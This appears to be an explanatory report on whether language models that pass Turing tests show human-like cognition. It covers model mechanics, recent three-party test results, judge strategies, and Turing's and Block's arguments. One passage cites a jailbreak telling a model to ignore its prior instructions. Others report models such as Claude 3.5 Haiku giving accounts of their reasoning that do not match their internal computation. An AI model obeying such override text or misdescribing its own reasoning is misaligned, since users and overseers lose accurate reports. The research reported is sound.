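# Do language models that pass conversational tests show human-like cognition?

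## What would count as human-like cognition, and how does a language model produce a reply?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2025, models instructed to play a human character have passed controlled versions of the Turing test, a text conversation after which a judge has to say which party is human. The dispute over what passing would mean is much older. Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think, and the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of successful behaviour could settle it. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe that the dispute has become less hypothetical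 now that models pass, and that researchers can also examine what happens inside the machine.

"Cognition" here means taking in information, representing it, and using it to solve problems or decide what to say. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount that cognitive science has described the human mind in these terms since the second half of the twentieth century. Conscious experience is a separate matter. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. A system could add numbers by the same steps as a schoolchild, and whether adding felt like anything to it would still be an open question. Experience matters to this report's question only where an argument about cognition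 depends on it.

### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like cognition" could mean three different things, and a single example, the sum 36 + 59, shows how they differ.

A system is human-like in output when people cannot tell what it produces from what a person would produce. This standard is easy to meet in arithmetic, where a pocket calculator gives the same answer, 95, as a language model or a person with a pencil. It is much harder to meet in open-ended conversation. The Turing test measures human-likeness in output.

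A system is human-like in pattern when it finds the same problems easy and hard as people do, and makes the same kinds of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025), to add pairs of random numbers from one to a hundred digits long and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except in a system that could run its own code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One was misaligning the two numbers by a few places, and the other was getting the carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. A schoolteacher would recognize both. But GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its input arrives in chunks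 of three digits. People have no comparable reason to find a 60-digit sum easier than a 59-digit one. The resemblance in pattern is therefore partial, and it took thousands of problems to find its limits.

A system is human-like in process when it reaches its answers by the same kind of internal steps as people do. For 36 + 59, that would mean adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this sum. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer (something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92), while the other worked out only the last digit (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5). Together they give 95. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums,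 as many people do, but the rest differs from the method taught in school. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The phrase "steps of the same kind" needs a level of description, because otherwise every machine would fail for lack of neurons. Keller and Eisenmann use the levels of the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical material that runs the procedure. Likeness in process concerns the procedure, so a silicon machine could in principle do addition the way a person does, including carrying the 1.

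Outside arithmetic, too, a model can be human-like in one sense but not another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares people with models on tasks such as rating how acceptable a sentence is, and concludes that models become highly competent while processing and representing language in strikingly different ways. Each sense requires its own evidence. Judges can assess output from a transcript, but assessing pattern requires many problems under comparable conditions, and assessing process requires access to the machine's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues find that behavioural evidence dominates the literature on machine cognition. Studies that alter a model's internal activity and observe the effect are scarce, partly because they need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method behind the Haiku result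 gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Competence and performance

A test records a system's performance, meaning what it did on one occasion. Since the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished performance from competence, the underlying knowledge that explains a capacity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and notes that evaluations often treat a good score as enough to show competence and a bad score as proof of its absence.

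Its example of a misleading success is BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by using a shortcut. If all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, BERT classified the second as following from the first. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". The shortcut works as long as the test contains few such pairs, so researchers vary the items before they conclude that a model has a capacity.

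A test-taker can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. In a false-belief test, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is away, and the test-taker is asked where he will look. A child may answer wrongly because she misunderstood the question. A model with no training as an assistant may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may favour the correct one, the blue cupboard. Test conditions can also be unequal, as when human participants get practice trials and the model gets none. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collects several such findings, including Hu and Frank's result that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

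People struggle with sentences such as "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually blame limited working memory, not ignorance of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this distinction does not apply to current models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what they do with these sentences. This is a fair objection to applying the human explanation wholesale to models, but other obstacles, such as answer format, plainly affect their scores. Anyone who attributes a model's failure to such an obstacle ought to remove it and show that the capacity then appears.

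### From text to a reply

Before the model processes the text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann note that one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. An embedding layer then turns each number into a vector, a long list of values set during training.

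The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Almost all current models use the transformer design, in which each block has an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position *i* the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and it compares the query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*:

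$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the key. The weights *a* add up to 1, so position *i* receives a weighted average of the values at those positions. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" can gain information about sport and lose information about animals. The feedforward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next block repeats both operations with its own learned weights.

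After the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, *T*, is a setting the operator chooses. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ..." as its example of the task. Suppose the vocabulary held only three candidates, with invented scores of 4 for "sun", 2 for "star" and 1 for "moon". At *T* = 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so "sun" has a probability of 54.6/64.7, or 84.4%.

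| Candidate | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| star | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| moon | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

A separate rule then picks one token. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at *T* = 1 "moon" comes up about once in 24 draws. Top-p sampling first discards the least likely tokens. With a threshold of 90%, "sun" and "star" already cover 95.8%, so "moon" is dropped and the probabilities of the other two rise to 88.1% and 11.9%. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Lin stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any particular sample from it. A transcript from a conversational test is one such sample,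 drawn under one set of sampling rules.

### Training, prompts and chain of thought

The weights get their values mainly in pretraining. Developers feed the network a very large body of text and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that really came next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

In the example, if the text continued with "sun", that position would add 0.17 to the loss. If it continued with "star", it would add 2.17, and training would adjust the weights so that "star" scored a little higher in that context. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that this objective and the basic transformer design have stayed remarkably consistent across most major models. According to Lin, the trained model approximates how language continues in a given context rather than looking up ready-made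 completions in a table.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. To make an assistant, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human ratings of its outputs. Lin points out that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people sometimes picture it as a removable filter over an unchanged model. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

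The prompt, the text the model is given before it begins its reply, varies from one conversation to the next. In a chat product, it includes the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. A persona prompt specifies what kind of person to play. It changes only this text, not the model's weights, so the same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and a bored teenager in another.

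Chain of thought is text in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. It helps because each written token becomes part of the input for the next, which keeps intermediate results available, and because the network runs many more times before it answers. Developers now train "reasoning" models specifically to write such text, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that it improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers has written out the school method, and its answer may depend on those lines, but they don't show how the network produced the 15. Haiku's account of carrying came after its answer and did not match its internal computation, so written steps alone are weak evidence that a model's process resembles a person's.

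### "It only predicts the next word"

The phrase accurately describes pretraining. Lin grants that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, and objects only to treating this as a complete account of what systems built on them can do. Keller and Eisenmann object to a different inference, that a simple training objective implies simple processing. They compare training to evolution, whose objectives amount to survival and reproduction but which produced territorial defence and social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complexity, but not that it did so in language models.

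Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe part of the missing mechanism. Later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so during training, errors in later predictions also change what the network computes at earlier positions. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on sequences whose first half was random and whose second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first. Registering that the preceding token was an "A" doesn't help predict the next token during the random half, but it helps with predictions in the second half. When the researchers blocked the training signal that flows back from later positions, the models could not learn the task. Ordinary next-token training therefore also teaches a network to compute things that are useful only for predicting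 later tokens.

The network may not compute its answers as a person would. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, answers the question of which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. It does this rather than step around a circle, even though its internal representations of the months lie in one. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind the work, reports that altering the internal sum changes the month the model names. It adds that the alterations were many times larger than natural activity, so the explanation is incomplete. Counting forward through the calendar would also have produced "February" and reduced the training loss just as well,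 so nobody could have worked out from the training objective alone which method the network uses.

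## How have language models done in conversational tests?

In 1950 Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, playing against a human, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in interpreting this comparison as Turing's criterion for passing. For example, if men fooled interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine would pass by fooling them in at least 30 out of 100.

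Later in the same article, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction was about computers around the year 2000 and was not part of the criterion. People have confused the two. At a 2014 event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the organizers used the 70% figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its mistakes.

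Recent experiments mostly use a third standard, which Turing did not propose. A machine passes if its win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, is at least 50%. Each game pits a machine against a person, so a judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time. This standard is at least as demanding as Turing's criterion, unless the men in his original game fool interrogators more than half the time. It also doesn't require experimenters to run the man-and-woman game.

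Other tests use a two-party format, in which the judge questions only one contestant. Turing suggested a version with a jury in 1952. In "Human or Not?", an online game with about 1.5 million players, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and recognized the bots 60% of the time. In another two-party study, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of games and GPT-4o in 77%. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge who sees only one contestant may be generally trusting or generally suspicious. The three-party game removes that problem, since the judge knows that exactly one of the two contestants is a machine and can compare them.

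### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the main evidence that models pass the three-party game. It appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant.

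The judge used a split screen that looked like a messaging application, with the person on one side and the machine on the other. The judge wrote first, and nobody could send two messages in a row. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that fast replies would not reveal which side was the machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

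Jones and Bergen tested two large language models that were recent at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. As baselines, they used the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three language models received a short prompt telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included the instructions that human players got, some facts about the interface, and recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

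| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
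| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three games out of four. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval shows how much of this could be luck:

$$0.728 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.728 \times 0.272}{254}} = 0.728 \pm 0.055$$

The interval runs from about 67% to 78%, well above 50%. The formula assumes the verdicts are independent, which is reasonable because no judge talked to this version of GPT-4.5 more than once.

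LLaMa's result is less secure than GPT-4.5's. Its overall rate of 56% combines a clear win among Prolific workers with 49 wins in 108 games among students. Jones and Bergen count the student result as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. But its interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so students may well have been able to pick out LLaMa more often than not. A standard of "not significantly below 50%" is easier to meet in a small experiment, where the interval is wide. GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this, since its whole interval lies above 50%.

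The table also shows that Turing's forecast would be a low pass mark. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the machine's win rate is 30%. GPT-4.5 passed that mark without a persona, and ELIZA came within three points of it among Prolific workers.

### What the persona prompt does

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. So a claim that a language model passed the Turing test applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt.

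In the UC San Diego press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able to work out what that requires. By his account, they succeeded by making human-like mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. A model that fails as a polite, well-informed assistant but passes as a bored young person had the competence to pass all along, even though its performance with the short prompt didn't show it. The short prompt does show that these models, when told only to seem human, did not produce a convincing imitation without further instructions.

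Temtsin and colleagues criticize an earlier two-party study for prompting the model to be young and sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at mathematics. They compare this with Eugene Goostman, whose age also gave judges a reason to expect little. The objection has some force, because a judge can hardly expose gaps in knowledge that a character admits to having. But low expectations alone don't explain a 73% win rate in the three-party game, where the machine has to seem more human than an actual person.

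A more recent experiment removed most of the researchers' influence on the prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human players received and asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model play its part well. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answer, and the model passed. Bergen's remark therefore seems to describe the models of 2025, not language models in general, although the length instruction was a useful hint that the model had not come up with.

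The Finnish result has a wide margin of error. Segersven and Henttonen scored it with an identification ratio, treating any verdict that a judge marked as uncertain as undecided:

$$IR = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{undecided}}$$

A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and 0 means they did no better than chance. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. With so few games, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two times in three.

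The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance. They expected judges to identify the model because there is much less Finnish than English for a model to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. The judges also had no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. However, the format was slower than a chat. The judge sent one question to both players and then saw both answers at once, which removed any clues from timing and interruption.

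### Does more time expose the machine?

Five minutes split between two conversations allows only a few questions, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, with the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Temtsin and colleagues report the same results in terms of judges' accuracy, with judges correctly identifying the person in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa.

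These results don't show whether GPT-4.5's win rate would also have dropped from 73% in longer games, because the model and the duration changed together. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. With Prolific workers as judges in both cases, its win rate was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones. The participants were different people and the numbers are modest, but within the five-minute games, judges who talked for longer were also more often right about LLaMa. More time probably helps judges a little, but in these experiments it didn't help them enough to identify the machine more often than not.

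Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. They ran both of Turing's games, one in which a man imitates a woman and one in which a computer imitates a human, with members of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They excluded people from computer science and philosophy from the second game because Turing had written that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. After other exclusions, 37 games of each kind remained. The computer was GPT-4-Turbo, and only one participant mistook it for the human. Both kinds of game took longer than five minutes on average, and the researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the positive results in other studies.

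The 15-minute games and the long Finnish ones make that explanation unlikely for newer models. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that have passed, and its successor GPT-4o won only 22% of its five-minute games in San Diego. GPT-4-Turbo's one win in 37 is an even lower rate, so the unlimited time may have made some difference. But a test of GPT-4-Turbo can't show that claims about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 are premature. Nobody has run Turing's full protocol, with the man-and-woman game as the benchmark, on a model that passes the 50% standard.

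### What judges ask, and what works

Turing expected the interrogator to ask about almost any field of human endeavour, but most of the San Diego judges made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the contestants' daily activities or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (a game could fall into several categories). In 19% they asked outright whether the contestant was human, and in just 12% they tested knowledge or reasoning.

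When explaining their choices, judges also most often cited style, such as a typing error (27%), and the flow of the conversation, such as a contestant who kept avoiding questions (23%). Some could only say that one of the two contestants felt right. The test therefore depended much more on how contestants conversed than on how well they solved problems. A model that passes it has shown that it can keep up a casual conversation in character. Only 12% of games included knowledge or reasoning questions, so the test gives little evidence about other abilities.

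Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before), but few tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the training text contains many descriptions of what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. They also warn that the bizarre messages and jailbreaks may have seemed to work only because sharper judges happened to use them.

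Judges were also more accurate when they cited a contestant's ignorance as a reason for their verdict, since a model that is trying to pass as human has to avoid answering questions that most people couldn't answer. A judge has reason to suspect a contestant that is too good at arithmetic or chemistry.

Students told humans from models more accurately than Prolific workers did. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they also did better with almost every other strategy, so those questions probably don't explain the difference. Shared local knowledge is a possible reason, according to UC San Diego's release, because a student can ask another student about the campus. No trait, including age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use, predicted accuracy in both groups.

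The Finnish judges also relied heavily on style, which misled them. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 question-and-answer rounds by the kind of evidence the judge used and computed the identification ratio for each kind. They agreed only moderately in their first sorting and settled their disagreements by discussion, so small differences between categories mean little.

| Evidence the judge relied on | Share of rounds | Identification ratio |
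|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self (memories, tastes, feelings) | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language (slang, grammar, spelling) | 33% | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and situation | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on the players' language were wrong far more often than right. The most common cue was colloquial Finnish. One judge asked the players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, then justified the verdict by citing a missing comma and an informal word form. People evidently still expect a machine to write correctly, but models no longer do so when told to sound like an ordinary person.

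### Reading a transcript and asking the questions

Jones and Bergen's judges could steer the conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, compared this with the easier task of reading what a person or machine has already produced. It is the largest project of its kind, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming the main colour of an image, listing the objects in it, and moving the eyes over it. In each test the judge saw a response and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

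Each task's score is the average of two percentages, expressed as a decimal: the share of human responses that judges labelled human and the share of machine responses that they labelled machine. A score of 0.5 means judges did no better than chance, and 1.0 means they were always right. Conversation scored 0.57, because judges recognized people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. Captions also scored 0.57, and word associations scored 0.53. Some of the machines were old and weak by current standards. Even so, judges labelled Blenderbot, an early chatbot, human in 67% of its conversations with another machine, slightly more often than they did people talking to each other (64%).

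The results were no longer close when judges could ask their own questions. In a live three-party test on a mobile app, judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. It had trouble with questions about family and values, answered technical questions too well, and sometimes identified itself as an AI. Differences in typing speed and message length may also have helped the judges. The researchers then replaced it with LLaMA-3-70B, with its safeguards switched off, and ran 188 games with 28 people. The judges began to make mistakes, but they still became more accurate as the conversation went on. A model that passes when judges only read transcripts can therefore fail when they ask the questions, so results from one kind of test should not be used in place of results from the other.

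A system's win rate is a poor guide to what else it can do. Zhang and colleagues could check this only for image captions, where researchers have standard scores that compare a machine's caption with captions written by people. These scores were barely correlated with how well a system passed for human. A system called GIT had a higher captioning score than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human, and some large general-purpose models were no better at it than older programs built only to write captions. Similarly, in the San Diego table, GPT-4o without a persona was no more convincing than ELIZA, although it is far more capable on tests of knowledge or reasoning.

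### Passing for a particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass for someone the judge knows. Their system imitated one of the researchers, using a language model that could search ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as judges. In some rounds they had to distinguish the system from the researcher, and in others the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the researcher. The rounds had set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges could not identify the researcher by asking personal questions.

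Judges picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over the imitating friend in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The first is compatible with judges being right anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time, so it doesn't show that friends can't tell the two apart. The second raises the possibility that a model with enough of someone's messages can imitate that person as well as a friend can. The test involved only one person to imitate, and its topics favoured neither side.

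Wellyanto and colleagues also review work that gives reason for caution. In one project, which also drew on a decade of one volunteer's messages, the imitations worked far better on strangers than on acquaintances. In another, researchers built "digital twins" from more than 500 survey answers per person and compared the twins' responses with the people's own on 164 new measures. The average correlation was only 0.20. A model may sound like a typical member of a group while missing what is distinctive about the individual, and a judge who has never met that person can't notice what is missing.

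### Differences that are absent and differences that go unread

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because their texts don't differ in any way that would help any judge, or because this judge misses the differences. The win rate is the same in both cases. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

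The researchers began with short stories from a psychological test, in which a character lies, jokes or misunderstands something and the reader has to explain why. People and GPT-5 wrote answers. The researchers kept only the correct ones, so that a failure to understand the story could not show whether a person or GPT-5 had written the answer. They made 120 pairs, each with one human and one GPT-5 answer to the same question. They had earlier done the same with GPT-4.

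To find out whether the answers differed, the researchers measured twelve features of each text, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the human answer in each pair from these features. It was right for 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs and 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs, so GPT-5's answers were closer to people's but still different. GPT-4's answers had been identifiable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were of normal length but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's.

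Then came the judges. For the GPT-5 pairs, 1,920 people each judged one pair, with instructions to find either the AI's answer or the human's. GPT-5 itself judged the same pairs. The researchers measured success by sensitivity, written *d′*:

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

A hit here means the judge says "the first one" when the first answer is the target, and a false alarm means the judge says it when the second answer is the target. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A judge who only guesses has a *d′* of 0. A judge with 65% hits and 35% false alarms has a *d′* of 0.77, and one who always picks the wrong answer has a negative *d′*.

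| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People looking for the AI's answer, *d′* | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human's answer, *d′* | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model looking for the AI's answer, *d′* | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model looking for the human's answer, *d′* | −1.11 | 2.01 |

A *d′* of 0.27 corresponds to being right about 55% of the time. People did little better than guessing on texts that a classifier could tell apart more than 90% of the time, so they struggled mostly because they missed differences between the texts. They still gave weight to length, which had been a good clue with GPT-4 but was now useless, and they made little use of punctuation. When asked to find the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users did better and relied more on the right features.

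GPT-5 was good at telling human answers from AI answers, but it could not fully explain how. For example, it described detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to judge detailed answers to be human. Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1 was wrong in a similar way.

The comparison is not quite fair to people, because the classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas each person gave a single verdict with no feedback. Zhang and colleagues' simple classifiers beat human judges at recognizing machine-written captions, but did worse than people when trained on only as many examples as people had received. With practice, people might learn to notice some of the differences they missed, although the short training that Zhang and colleagues gave their judges produced no significant improvement.

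Zhao and colleagues also used single written answers, not live conversation. They did not tell GPT-5 to sound human, and a persona prompt might have removed the clues the classifier used, such as tidy spelling. However, a live judge can ask for more text and choose the subject. Nobody has published results from a classifier trained on the San Diego transcripts, so it is unknown how much information about the writer they contain.

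If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human in about half its games. They picked it in 73%, so they must have been noticing real differences between the two contestants but misinterpreting them, as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language.

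## Does passing a conversational test show that a machine thinks?

The judges in San Diego and Finland had to decide which contestant was human. Nobody asked them whether the other contestant was thinking, and it takes a further argument to get from the first question to the second. Turing gave one in his 1950 article, in reply to the objection that a machine might produce the right words with no thought behind them. He pointed out that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either. The only way to be certain that someone else thinks would be to be that person, so people follow a polite convention that everyone does. In steps, the argument runs:

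1. People credit one another with thought on the strength of what they say and do.
2. Behaviour that is good enough evidence of thought in one case is good enough in another, unless the two cases differ in some way that matters.
3. A machine that passes the test converses as a person does.
4. So, unless the machine differs from people in some way that matters, consistency requires crediting it with thought as well.

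Turing did not intend his test as a definition of thinking. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing conceded that "can it pass?" and "do machines think?" are different questions, though close enough for his purposes. He also considered passing sufficient but not necessary for thought, so a machine that fails may still think.

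The weak step in the argument from the results so far is the claim that the machine converses as a person does, because people usually judge each other's minds on far more than five minutes of small talk. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks addressed this weakness in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the San Diego experiments.) According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people recognize general intelligence in each other from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They say that no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates, and they want machines judged by the same standard. Johnson, who announced the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the next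 includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues judged that leading models had reached the lower two.

This wider record answers the complaint about small talk, but the machine may still differ from people in a way that matters. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued that it does in a comment under the Daily Nous article. In his view, people infer intelligence as the best explanation of what someone does, and a good inference of this kind uses everything known about the source. A shopper can tell at a glance that something on a supermarket shelf is fruit, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit. Likewise, it is relevant that a human speaker has an ordinary human brain and that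 engineers built the language model. Maudlin would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

He is right that how a performance was produced affects what it is evidence for. But the fruit example doesn't show how much the evidence weakens, which depends on how likely a convincing imitation is.

### The lookup-table machine

Maudlin also relies on a much older objection, that a large enough table of stored replies could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had the idea in 1956. As McDermott reports, they held that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses. The version philosophers discuss comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and people often call his machine Blockhead.

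Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of sentence sequences can be typed in that time. A vast team of programmers goes through them and keeps every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores all these conversations, so it has a reply to anything the judge types. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

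Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun in the same conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they give no evidence about his own ability.

The argument refutes a definition that some philosophers and AI researchers had held, that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it. Block makes this point when he considers the size of the machine. By his rough figures, an hour of conversation allows 10^1500 sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

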